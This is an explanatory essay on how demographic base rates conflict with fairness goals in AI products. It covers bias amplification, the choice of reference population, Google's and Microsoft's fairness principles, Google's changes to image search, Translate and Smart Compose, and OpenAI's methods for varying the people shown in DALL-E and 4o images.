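# Demographic base rates and fairness principles in AI products

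## What base rates are and how fairness principles come into conflict with them

A base rate is the share of a population that has some trait, such as the share of nurses who are women or the share of borrowers who default. Base rates often differ between social groups, and they come up constantly in AI products. A chatbot quotes them, an image generator has to give every doctor it draws an apparent sex, and a credit model learns patterns that correlate with group membership. Companies promise that these products will be accurate and will treat groups fairly, but when groups differ in the data, a company may need different outputs to keep each promise.

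About 30% of chief executives in the United States are women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) gives the figure as 31%, based on 2023 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Suppose three image systems each receive the same request for a photo of a chief executive a thousand times. The prompt is unspecified, meaning that it mentions a person without giving sex, race or age. One system returns 5% women, another 30%, and the third 50%. Which system is accurate, and which is fair?

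The system that shows women in 30% of its pictures matches the workforce, so it has the best claim to accuracy. That accuracy applies only to the thousand pictures as a whole. No single picture is wrong, because the person in it does not exist. It is less clear which system is fairest. Few people would defend the 5% system, which makes women in the job nearly invisible. The 30% system reflects the current workforce, but past discrimination may have helped shape that workforce. The 50% system shows women and men equally often, a balance the profession has not yet had.

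In an earlier study of Google Image Search, Kay and colleagues distinguished stereotype, reality and balanced models of representation. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) build on this scheme and see problems even with the reality and balanced models. They argue that matching labour statistics can "naturalize inequities", and that showing men and women in equal numbers can produce a "surface fairness" that hides deeper disparities. They treat the statistics as a description of the workforce, not as an ideal.

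Real products vary at least as much as the imaginary ones. For *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Choi, Chung and Sun (2026) asked three image generators 300 times each, in the summer of 2024, for a physician specialising in critical care medicine for adults. Women make up 27.3% of US physicians practising in that field. Midjourney 6.0 showed 9.3% women, Stable Diffusion 3.0 showed 19.7%, and DALL-E 3 showed 78.3%, so none matched either the base rate or parity.

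Researchers who try to correct such systems have to specify a target distribution, which is the mix of groups that a developer wants the outputs to show. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as a group's share of the output minus its share of the target. In the paper, the target may be the mix in the data or an even split, "depending on the notion of fairness". With a target of 30% women, the three imaginary systems have biases of −25, 0 and +20 percentage points. With a target of 50%, the same pictures have biases of −45, −20 and 0.

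The choice of target can reverse a ranking. *Debias Anything* (2026), which presents a method for balancing the output of image generators, scores every occupation by √2·|p − ½|, where p is the share of women, so the target is always one half. After correction, 57% of the generated firefighters and 71% of the generated nurses are women, so the firefighters score better. But in the BLS figures that Gupta and Brown use, 8% of firefighters and 87% of registered nurses are women. Measured against those figures, the generated firefighters are off by 49 percentage points and the nurses by 16.

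### Three uses of a base rate

When a user asks what share of chief executives are women, the system is reporting a base rate. The correct answer for the United States in 2023 is 31%, so a developer who wanted the answer to show parity would have to give a false figure. Fairness is still relevant, but only to which statistic the system picks and whether it explains where the difference comes from.

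When a user asks for a picture of a chief executive, or a short story about one, without specifying a real person, there are no facts about that person for the output to get right. The base rate can apply only to the mix of people across many outputs, and how closely that mix should match it depends on the outputs' purpose. A chart of today's profession and a recruitment poster can reasonably show different mixes.

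A bank deciding on a loan is judging an individual. Whether the applicant will repay is a fact about that person, and the bank usually has a record that bears on it. The group's default rate is weak evidence by comparison, and using it holds the applicant responsible for what other people did. Microsoft's *Understand Responsible AI* uses a loan model as its example of fairness and says the predictions should be free of bias based on gender, ethnicity or other factors that unfairly favour one group.

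A principle that works for one of these uses often fails for another. "Match the statistics" is correct for reporting and defensible for depicting, but in lending it would mean turning down a sound applicant because of the group's average. "Ignore sex" is a natural rule for lending, although mathematical results limit how many kinds of fairness one score can satisfy at once when base rates differ. In reporting, it leaves the user's question unanswered. In depicting, it leaves the result dependent on the training data, because a realistic portrait will usually look like a man or a woman whatever the developer intended. "Treat the groups equally" is one reasonable policy for pictures, but it would make a table of statistics false. For loans, it could mean applying the same rule to everyone or approving each group at the same rate, and these conflict when default rates differ.

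These uses are not always easy to separate. Sex is sometimes proper evidence about an individual, as when a doctor estimates breast cancer risk. Still, much of the disagreement over particular products arises because people differ on which use is involved.

### Why a best guess amplifies

A system that learns from data often exaggerates the base rates in that data, so its output is more lopsided than the base rate it is measured against. This is called bias amplification, and one of its causes is simple arithmetic.

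Suppose that 70% of a group are men, and a system must name one sex for each member with nothing else to go on. If it answers "man" with probability q, the share of correct answers is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

Accuracy rises steadily with q, the probability of answering "man", so it is highest at q = 1. Answering "man" every time is right in 70% of cases, but the output is 100% men. Sampling in proportion, with q = 0.7, yields the correct mix of 70% men, but only 58% of the individual answers are right. A coin toss is right 50% of the time. Optimising accuracy per answer removes the minority from the output whenever there is a majority, even one of 51%, so a developer who wants an accurate mix has to accept more individual errors.

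Real classifiers have more information to use, such as a photograph, but it helps only to the extent that it separates the classes. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) works out the case in which the features follow bell curves. The distortion in the most accurate possible classifier then depends only on the base rate and the distance between the two classes' curves. With a base rate of 75% and curves half a standard deviation apart, the paper's formula implies that this classifier predicts the majority class about 99% of the time, and any correction makes it less accurate. The paper also cites a well-known image-labelling case in which women were twice as likely as men to be the person cooking in the data, and five times as likely in the model's predictions.

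Amplification is not always necessary for accuracy. Leino and colleagues identify another kind, which arises when training data are scarce. The standard training method, gradient descent, then gives too much weight to weakly informative features. If more of those features point towards one class, the predictions tilt that way even when the classes are split evenly. Removing those features reduced the bias without reducing accuracy. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, reach a related theoretical result that training on imbalanced groups can produce a predictor that has learned little beyond the majority's traits, and that getting past this stage takes additional training. In controlled experiments, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, found amplification mainly where a person's group was easier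 to recognise than the thing the model was supposed to predict. A developer who defends a lopsided classifier on grounds of accuracy should therefore provide some evidence of which kind of amplification it has.

Image generators and chatbots sample their outputs, so they do not have to guess. A perfect sampler would return men 70% of the time, but in practice the settings that make outputs look good also make them more typical. Many image generators have a guidance scale, which sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt. Raising it by w multiplies the odds of each candidate image by its fit to the prompt, raised to the power w. If the model rates pictures of men as a slightly better fit for "engineer", say by 1.2 to 1, then raising the scale by 5 increases that ratio to about 2.5 to 1. In the simplest case, this takes a 70% majority to 85%. Kim and colleagues observed this drift towards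 the majority in working image models. They also found that models others had debiased at one setting became unbalanced at other settings.

Language models can come even closer to always making the single best guess. Van der Linden and colleagues had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, with each request in a separate conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The models mostly assigned the same sex to every worker in a given occupation. Each profile was plausible by itself, so the distortion was visible only when many were viewed together.

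If answering one request at a time is part of the trouble, asking for several people at once should help. Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, using four image generators and ten medical roles. In pictures of one person, Midjourney showed 44% women on average, but the share was 8% for heads of intensive care and 82% for pain fellows. In its pictures of ten people, the share of women was 50%. Several imbalances shrank across the four generators, though heads of department stayed mostly male. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just ten group pictures per role from each generator.

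### Accurate about whom

A set of pictures can be accurate only relative to a reference population, the population from which the base rate comes. Choosing one means specifying the country, the period, and whether to count people who hold the job, people training for it, or everyone qualified to do it. The critical care figures show how much this choice can matter.

| Share of women (Choi and colleagues) | Adult critical care | Paediatric critical care |
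|---|---|---|
| Practising physicians | 27.3% | 49.6% |
| Trainees | 34.7% | 65.2% |
| Midjourney 6.0 | 9.3% | 20.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 19.7% | 60.3% |
| DALL-E 3 | 78.3% | 77.3% |

Stable Diffusion's pictures of paediatricians show a higher proportion of women than there is among practising physicians. The difference from the proportion among trainees is small enough to be due to chance. The prompt used the term "a physician", which includes both groups, so it doesn't determine which base rate to use.

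Base rates vary by country as well as by career stage. *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* reports that 62% of US physicians are men, so 38% are women. *Seeing Is Believing?* puts women at 53% of specialty doctors in England, based on National Health Service recruitment data. A generator that showed 45% women in both countries would overrepresent women in the US and underrepresent them in England.

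Even when the country and year are fixed, it may be unclear which occupation to count. Gupta and Brown had to match the prompt "cleaner" to an official category, but women make up 29% of janitors and building cleaners and 89% of maids and housekeepers. They used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution about it. The figure for "scientist", 48% women, combines physicists (about 20%) with psychologists (about 75%). The BLS has no category for "babysitter". In hiring, the useful reference population is usually the qualified applicants, and a count of current employees will understate the share of women among them if employers have been turning qualified women away.

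The choice between US and global base rates sometimes makes little difference. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) compared images from 13 commercial generators with both US and global labour data. Men hold about 81% of stereotypically male jobs in the US and 85% worldwide, but appeared in 93% of the pictures of those jobs, so the generators exaggerated the imbalance by either standard. The results for stereotypically female jobs are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Men hold 17% of those jobs in the US and 20% worldwide, and appeared in 22.5% of the pictures, so the pictures were, if anything, slightly less lopsided than the workforce.

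Demographic proportions can also change at several stages between the real world and a generated image. Official records sort people into categories that may not match the prompt. Training data consist largely of whatever people photographed and posted, which is not a representative sample of any workforce. Training, guidance settings and product decisions then alter the mix again. A model's tendency to favour the majority cannot explain every result. Gupta and Brown report that 92% of US hair stylists are women, but that women made up only 31% of those in images from SDXL, a widely used version of Stable Diffusion. Amplifying the base rate would have pushed the share of women towards 100%, so something else must have lowered it, and comparing images with labour statistics cannot identify the stage at which that happened.

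The term "bias amplification" is used across more than one of these stages. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, traces the term to work by Zhao and colleagues and defines it relative to the training data. By that definition, a model that exactly reproduces a badly skewed photo collection shows no amplification. Gupta and Brown use the workforce as the baseline, and the same model could score very badly against it.

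### What Google and Microsoft have promised

One of the seven objectives in Google's AI Principles, published in 2018, is "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", particularly bias related to characteristics such as race, gender, nationality, income and political or religious belief. Another objective commits the company to making "high-quality and accurate information" available. Google conceded at the time that "distinguishing fair from unfair biases is not always simple" and that the answer differs across cultures. The principles contain no definition of unfair bias and no rule for cases where accurate information reinforces a stereotype.

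In February 2025 Google replaced the list with three broad tenets. *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* attributes the change to the spread of the technology, the growth of common international standards and global competition over AI. News coverage such as Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) focused on the deleted pledge about weapons. Google also cut the fairness promise to one phrase, "avoid unfair bias", at the end of a clause about testing and safeguards in *Our AI Principles*. It dropped the list of characteristics, the admission of difficulty and the explicit promise of accurate information. An archived copy from September 24, 2026, in ConductAtlas' *google ai principles*, has the same phrase.

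Microsoft went into far more detail. The second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft (2022) wrote for its own product teams (OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, describes how models should behave), contains three fairness goals:

- F1, quality of service: a system should work similarly well for different demographic groups.
- F2, allocation: a system that helps distribute things like jobs, credit or housing should be built in a way that "minimizes disparities in outcomes" between groups.
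- F3, representation: a system that describes or depicts people should minimise "stereotyping, demeaning, and erasing" them.

F2 covers systems that judge individuals, and F3 covers systems that depict people. Neither goal sets a numerical limit. Under F2, each team sets its own maximum difference between groups, works to reduce the gap, and documents any "justifiable factors" that explain the remaining gap. Microsoft gives examples of such factors for F1, including background noise in speech recognition, but none for F2, so a lender's team cannot tell from the text whether a real difference in default rates would count. Microsoft acknowledges that reducing gaps may appear to affect performance and that "it is seldom clear how to make such trade-offs", and says teams should consult their attorney.

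The 2022 text is no longer current. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a redesigned Standard, with separate chapters for developing and deploying AI and extra requirements for particular scenarios.

Microsoft's 2022 version of F3 names harms but doesn't specify a target distribution or reference population. A team could use it to reject the image system that showed 5% women among chief executives, but the text gives no basis for choosing between the systems that showed 30% and 50%.

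## Google's search results, translations and suggested replies

Google has addressed gendered job data differently in at least three products. In image search, it seems to have changed the mix of pictures for some queries. In Google Translate, it began showing feminine and masculine versions together. In Gmail's Smart Compose, which finishes sentences as people type, it stopped suggesting "him" and "her".

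### Image search

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) measured how far the gender balance in image results departed from that of the US workforce. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each occupation, had three crowd workers label the people in each image as women or men, and compared the totals with BLS figures. They dropped occupations whose images were hard to label, such as firefighters, who often appeared as dark silhouettes that some of the crowd workers marked as male anyway. This left 45 occupations.

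Women's share of the image results was fairly close to their share of the workforce. For an occupation that was half women, the researchers' model estimated that women made up about 45% of the people in the images (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). The researchers also found weak evidence that the images exaggerated existing imbalances (p = 0.06). Both effects lower women's share of the images in male-dominated occupations, but they roughly cancel in female-dominated ones, so women were under-represented mainly in the male-dominated occupations.

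The problem lies partly in how the results portray people, not only in the share of each sex. Many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not work in construction. Across occupations, raters found pictures of the minority sex slightly less professional and less appropriate. The researchers point out that the raters' own stereotypes may explain some of that difference.

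To test whether skewed results change what people believe, Kay and colleagues asked participants to estimate the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later they saw a page of images whose sex ratio the researchers had set, and estimated again. In the second estimate, the page had a weight of 0.07 and the participant's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.80. Replacing an all-male page with an all-female one would therefore move the average estimate by about 7 percentage points, and correcting a page from 45% women to 50% would move it by about a third of a point. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect, but the experiment measured only a single viewing, immediately afterward.

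The study also found a commercial reason not to correct the skew. People rated a page of results more highly when it matched the stereotype of the occupation, and they tended to pick stereotypical images for a business presentation. Kay and colleagues thought that matching the workforce's gender ratio would barely lower perceived quality, because the results were already close to it, but that showing equal numbers of women and men would probably lower ratings in the short term. They took no position on which approach a search engine should choose.

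Google later claimed to have fixed the problem, according to the University of Washington, where both Kay's team and a later group of auditors worked. By early 2022, the share of women in the results for "CEO" matched current labour statistics. If Google set that share deliberately, it was trying to reflect the workforce rather than show equal numbers of women and men.

The correction did not extend far beyond that query. Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, found that "CEO United States" returned almost all men and "CEO UK" only men. "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also gave different shares of women. They concluded that search companies had been patching individual queries after bad publicity. That is plausible, but they could not see inside the systems, and adding a country also brings up different web pages. In a test of ten occupations on four search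 engines, they found the same sensitivity to wording at Baidu, Naver and Yandex, so such a change in results does not prove that Google had patched "CEO".

Feng and Shah also tried to correct the results. They scored each list by its distance from the labour statistics, with zero as a perfect match. The Google results for "CEO United States" scored 0.172. Randomly swapping images lowered this only to 0.144, even at the strongest setting they reported. An algorithm that used the labour statistics to move up pictures of whichever sex was under-represented so far lowered it to 0.021. For nurses, random swapping made the match slightly worse (from 0.115 to 0.128), while the algorithm improved it to 0.066. Random swapping helps when pictures of the missing group are further down the list, but it doesn't aim for a particular mix. The algorithm does, so it needs a sex label for every picture and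 a decision about which workforce to match.

A much larger audit suggests that the average skew remained after whatever Google did for "CEO". *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) examined the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, collected in August 2020. The researchers could match 685 occupations with US labour statistics. These occupations averaged 46% women in the statistics and about 42.5% in the images (0.08 and 0.15 on a scale from −1, all women, to 1, all men). The gap of 3.5 points is not very different from the 5 points that Kay and colleagues estimated for a balanced occupation in 2013, although the two studies used different occupations and methods.

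Guilbeault and colleagues report that the same occupations averaged zero in text from Google News, and conclude that images are more biased than text. The comparison with the labour statistics is firmer than the comparison with text. The text score measures how closely a job title is associated with words such as "he" and "she", and the researchers converted it to the same scale, so a score of zero does not mean that half the people in the articles were women.

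Their experiment gives better evidence that pictures matter. They asked 423 people to look up occupations, or unrelated things such as apples, and then to say which sex they associated with each occupation. Those who searched for pictures of the occupations gave more strongly gendered answers than those who searched for text, by 0.06 on average. For the job of model, the average answer was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches. People who searched for text about the occupations answered much like those who looked up unrelated things.

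A page of image results can also show the right number of women but misrepresent their ages. According to *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), women in Google's images look younger than the men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year the team examined, while the images showed the reverse. Participants in an experiment searched for pictures of occupations, then guessed the age of people in each job. Those who chose a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower, on average, than a control group. Re-ranking by sex alone would leave the age gap in the images in place. The researchers criticise companies for relying too much on simple filtering (Stanford University, 2025).

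The evidence therefore suggests that results for some well-known queries were corrected while others stayed skewed. Even the 2025 paper reuses the Google pictures from the 2024 study, so it doesn't show whether the results have improved since 2020.

### Translation

Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for he, she and it, so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". A system that gives only one English translation usually has to choose a gender that the Turkish does not specify. Google Translate learned to make this choice using hundreds of millions of existing translations on the web. According to Google's *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018), it tended to use masculine forms for words such as "doctor" and "strong", and feminine forms for "nurse" and "beautiful".

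Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) tested this in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. In April 2018, they put 1,019 job titles from the BLS into simple sentences of the form "he/she is an engineer", in 12 languages that do not mark gender in such sentences, and used Google Translate to translate them into English. It produced "he" in 58.9% of cases, "she" in 11.8% and a neutral pronoun in 15.9%. In the rest, the researchers could not identify a pronoun. "She" therefore made up 17% of the gendered pronouns, while women made up 41.3% of the workers by the paper's count.

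A tendency to choose the single most likely option, which turns a majority of cases into nearly all of the output, explains only part of this. The table compares women's share of the workforce in several fields with the share of "she" among translations that used "he" or "she", calculated from the paper's figures.

| Field (Prates and colleagues) | Women in the US workforce | "She" among gendered pronouns |
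|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 36% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 75.0% | 30% |
| Education, training and library | 73.0% | 31% |
| Computer and mathematical | 25.5% | 6% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16.2% | 3% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 12% |

Google Translate used "he" more often than "she" in every field, including those where most workers are women. If its pronouns had matched the workforce, it would have used "she" for most healthcare jobs. In construction, however, it used "she" more often than employment statistics would predict. The training text probably favored "he" in general and also contained occupational stereotypes.

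The results also varied widely by source language. "She" made up about 4% of the gendered pronouns in translations from Turkish and about 38% in those from Finnish. The list of jobs was the same, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps the translated texts available for each language. Unusually, 59% of translations from Basque had a neutral pronoun.

Prates and colleagues counted a translation system as biased if it used "he" more often than the share of men in the job would justify. Google adopted a different definition. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) defines bias as "making a gender choice in the translation that is unspecified in the source". A system that wrote "she" in exactly 41.3% of these sentences and "he" in the rest, with the right proportions within each job, would pass the researchers' test but fail Google's on every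 sentence. Google's definition needs no labour statistics, so it avoids the question of whether US figures are a sensible baseline for a Turkish sentence.

Google's remedy, launched in December 2018, was to show both versions. It covered single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and whole sentences from Turkish into English. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes how the Turkish system worked:

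1. A classifier decided whether the Turkish text left the person's sex open. A list of pronouns would not have been enough, because "Biliyor mu?" can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" without containing a pronoun at all. Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous in this way.
2. The translation model produced a feminine and a masculine version. Google had trained it to respond to a marker at the start of the sentence that specified which one to write.
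3. A final check compared the two. If they differed in anything except gender, even a small choice of wording, the user saw only the single default translation.

The last step caused the most trouble. The model generated the two versions independently, so they often differed in wording, and Google failed to show both for up to 40% of eligible queries. Users still got the old default for those queries. The classifier also needed a lot of training data for each new source language.

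In 2020 Google replaced this system with one that edits a finished translation. It translates the sentence once and checks whether a gender-neutral sentence has produced a gendered translation. If so, a second model rewrites the English with the other gender, and the system checks that nothing else has changed. To train this second model, Google swapped the pronouns in ordinary English sentences. Because "her" can correspond to "him" or "his", a language model had to pick the version that read best.

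With the new method, Google measured a 95% reduction in bias for Turkish, up from 60% with the old one, and at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. Google used its own definition of bias and measured the reductions against a system that shows only one translation. When Google's system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

Google's remedy of offering one feminine and one masculine translation still has gaps. It began with single words and short sentences, and longer text is harder because a passage with three people of unspecified sex has eight possible combinations of "he" and "she". In the 2018 announcement, Google also promised to address non-binary gender, but the two versions leave it out. According to Google's current help page, the feature does not yet work with all Translate options.

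Tests from 2025 show how much a system's default still matters when it gives a single answer. *Translate With Care* (2025) includes cases in which a pronoun could refer to either a man or a woman, and choosing a gender based on traits such as intelligence, wealth or leadership would reveal a stereotype. Google Translate used "he" in 75% of these cases and "she" in 19%. OpenAI's GPT-4, an older model, used neutral pronouns in only 2.5%. A smaller translation model that the researchers had trained on their own examples did so in 93%, so "they" was a realistic option. These sentences are quite different from the ones Prates and colleagues used, so the results don't show a trend since 2018. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) introduces benchmarks for measuring the problem in Basque, a less-studied language.

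### Smart Compose

Smart Compose predicts the next few words of an email. In January 2018, Google staff noticed that it suggested "him" when a user mentioned meeting an investor. The team tried several fixes, none of which worked perfectly, according to Mashable. It then removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions before the public launch in May. Reuters reported the episode that November after interviewing Gmail product manager Paul Lambert, and Public Radio East also covered it in *Google Tweaks Email Program That Assumed An Investor Was Male* (2018).

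When a user writes about meeting an investor, that investor is a specific person, and the user usually knows whether to write "him" or "her". A wrong suggestion gets that person's gender wrong, regardless of what proportion of investors are men. Slator quoted Lambert as saying that "not all 'screw-ups' are equal" and that gender was "a big, big thing".

His argument can be put as arithmetic. Suppose a correct suggestion benefits the user by b, a wrong one does harm c, and the system gives its pronoun a probability p of being right. Suggesting the pronoun is worthwhile only if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, so p must exceed c/(b + c). If a wrong pronoun does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, p must be above 95%. Saving someone three or four keystrokes is a small benefit, so the threshold should be high.

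Google could have set such a threshold instead of banning the pronouns. That would have kept the easy cases, such as "her" after a mention of someone's sister. But it would also have allowed "him" for any job where the system was confident enough, such as a trade with 97% men, and all the errors would then affect women in that trade. A system could try to separate evidence about the person from evidence about the job, but language models learn both from the same text, and Google evidently did not find a fix it trusted.

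The ban therefore removed correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'* reported that after "I love", Smart Compose might offer "you" or "it" but never "him" or "her". Having to type those pronouns is a trivial inconvenience for most people. Google says it introduced the ban before the public launch, so the public never had the pronoun suggestions.

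### What each remedy gives up

Showing both translations avoids specifying the person's sex when the original sentence doesn't. In exchange, the user has to choose between two answers. The display also doesn't indicate which is more likely, so a Turkish sentence about a construction worker is treated the same way as one about a teacher. This is a small loss in translation, because the original sentence didn't contain that information. According to Google's *Get gendered translations*, the two versions appear alphabetically by gender label, which in English puts the feminine first.

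Withholding a suggestion adds no false information, but it discards the system's good evidence along with the bad. It works in Smart Compose because users already know what they want to say and can type it quickly. It would be useless in translation, where the reader may depend on the system for the whole sentence.

The original ranking of image search results reflects, imperfectly, which pictures are on the web and which ones people find relevant. Rebalancing the results to match labour statistics makes them represent the workforce more accurately, but loses some of that information. Showing equal numbers from each group represents neither the web nor the workforce accurately, though it may do more to widen people's idea of who can do the job. Users are also less likely to notice rebalanced pictures than Google Translate's paired translations, because Translate displays a message above the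 two versions, while an adjusted page of pictures can look like any other.

An image search for "CEO" has to show some demographic mix of people, so Google can only choose the mix or accept the one its ranking produces. It had the same choice with Gemini's image generator, and in 2024 it withdrew the generator's ability to depict people.

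## People in OpenAI's image generators

OpenAI has faced the same choice as Google since April 2022, when it gave a limited group of users access to DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI has tried to influence the mix of people in its images by reweighting its training data, adding words to prompts, having ChatGPT rewrite prompts, and changing how it trains its models. Its stated target for these changes has also shifted.

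### Filtering the training data

DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Before training it, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures. To test these filters, the company trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. In a 2022 post, OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased. Either would lead the filters to remove more pictures of women.

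OpenAI used the words in captions as a rough measure of who was in the pictures. Filtering cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined mentions. This shift is small compared with the change in the pictures of chief executives. Filtering may have removed a larger share of women from some kinds of picture than the average over all captions suggests, or the model may have amplified a small imbalance, but the word counts can't show which explanation is right.

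The remedy was to give more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filters had thinned out. OpenAI explained the idea with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and counting each dog picture twice restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and gave each picture the weight

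P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set therefore gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the pet example, the formula gives dogs a weight of 1.5 and cats 0.75, the required ratio of two to one. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would respond to broad categories of picture instead of relearning the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

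At this stage, OpenAI aimed to match the unfiltered data, including whatever biases it had. Reweighting could undo the filter's effect on pictures of chief executives, but the model trained on unfiltered data had also favoured men.

### Added words in DALL-E 2

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E's images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That number is hard to interpret without the starting point, since it could mean an increase from 1% to 12% of users or from 8% to 96%. The figure also measures users' impressions, not the share of each group in the images.

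OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but users had a good idea by the end of the day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". The prompt stops mid-sentence, so if the system appends "black", the model receives "a sign that spells black" and paints that word on the sign.

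Others got similar results. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked DALL-E 2 for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022). Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that coherent text rarely appears in generated images unless it is in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts "with weights based on the world's population".

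The world's population is an odd benchmark for the people in a particular job. About half of all people are women, but only 8% of US firefighters are, so a generator that meets OpenAI's target will greatly overstate the share of women in that occupation. People also don't agree on how to divide the world's population by race, and OpenAI did not give the weights in its announcement.

Offert and Phan object that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". In their view, pictures made without the added words accurately showed how white Western visual culture has been, and adding the words hid this. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster". These critics are right that the model was unchanged. That may not matter much to someone who just wants varied pictures, but a user who doesn't know about the added words cannot tell which features of a picture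 come from the training data and which come from OpenAI's policy.

### Prompt rewriting in DALL-E 3

OpenAI put ChatGPT between the user and the image model for DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document on the product's risks and safeguards, describes the process, which works roughly as follows:

1. The user describes a picture to ChatGPT.
2. ChatGPT writes a more detailed prompt, following standing instructions from OpenAI known as a system prompt. If the request leaves people's traits open, ChatGPT can fill them in.
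3. DALL-E 3 draws the picture from the rewritten prompt, and image classifiers check the result.

In an early trial, the people in DALL-E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting users' prompts so that they described a wider range of people. It also loosened the broad filters on its training data and relied more on narrow ones, which it says reduced the bias against generating women. OpenAI no longer tied the mix of people to the world's population, and it conceded that the result might not match the make-up of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

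OpenAI compared several versions of the rewriting system on tasks that represented its ideal behaviour. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The system scored 60.8 with the old instructions and 64.0 with the new ones. Having a second language model rewrite the prompt again helped more than the new instructions did, raising the score to about 71 even with the old instructions and to as much as 77.1 overall. OpenAI still launched with the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience.

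Rewriting a prompt can also change things the user cared about. One prompt asked for tiny potato kings on thrones, and ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to the crowd of potatoes. In another test, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the background as well as the man. Traits can also spread between people. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity. Rewriting the prompt therefore gives only partial control over who appears in the picture.

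### Measurements for 4o and later models

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced 4o image generation, which is part of the GPT-4o model itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests with unspecified prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It uses three measures:

- *Class distribution* is the share of the people shown who belong to each category.
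- *Frequency of heterogeneous outputs* is the share of prompts that produce more than one category in 20 attempts.
- *Skew* is Shannon entropy, on a scale from 0 (everyone in one category) to 1 (equal shares). For two sexes, with women's share p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Prompts for one person (OpenAI) | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
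| People with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced both sexes | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for sex | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The newer model's images are more varied on every measure. Its images of groups are even more balanced, where 44% of the people are women and every prompt produced both sexes.

The figures for individuals also show that the imbalance lies within particular prompts. A split of 79% men and 21% women has an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27, probably because it calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. If so, many prompts returned nearly all men or nearly all women, and the 21% comes largely from the prompts that returned nearly all women.

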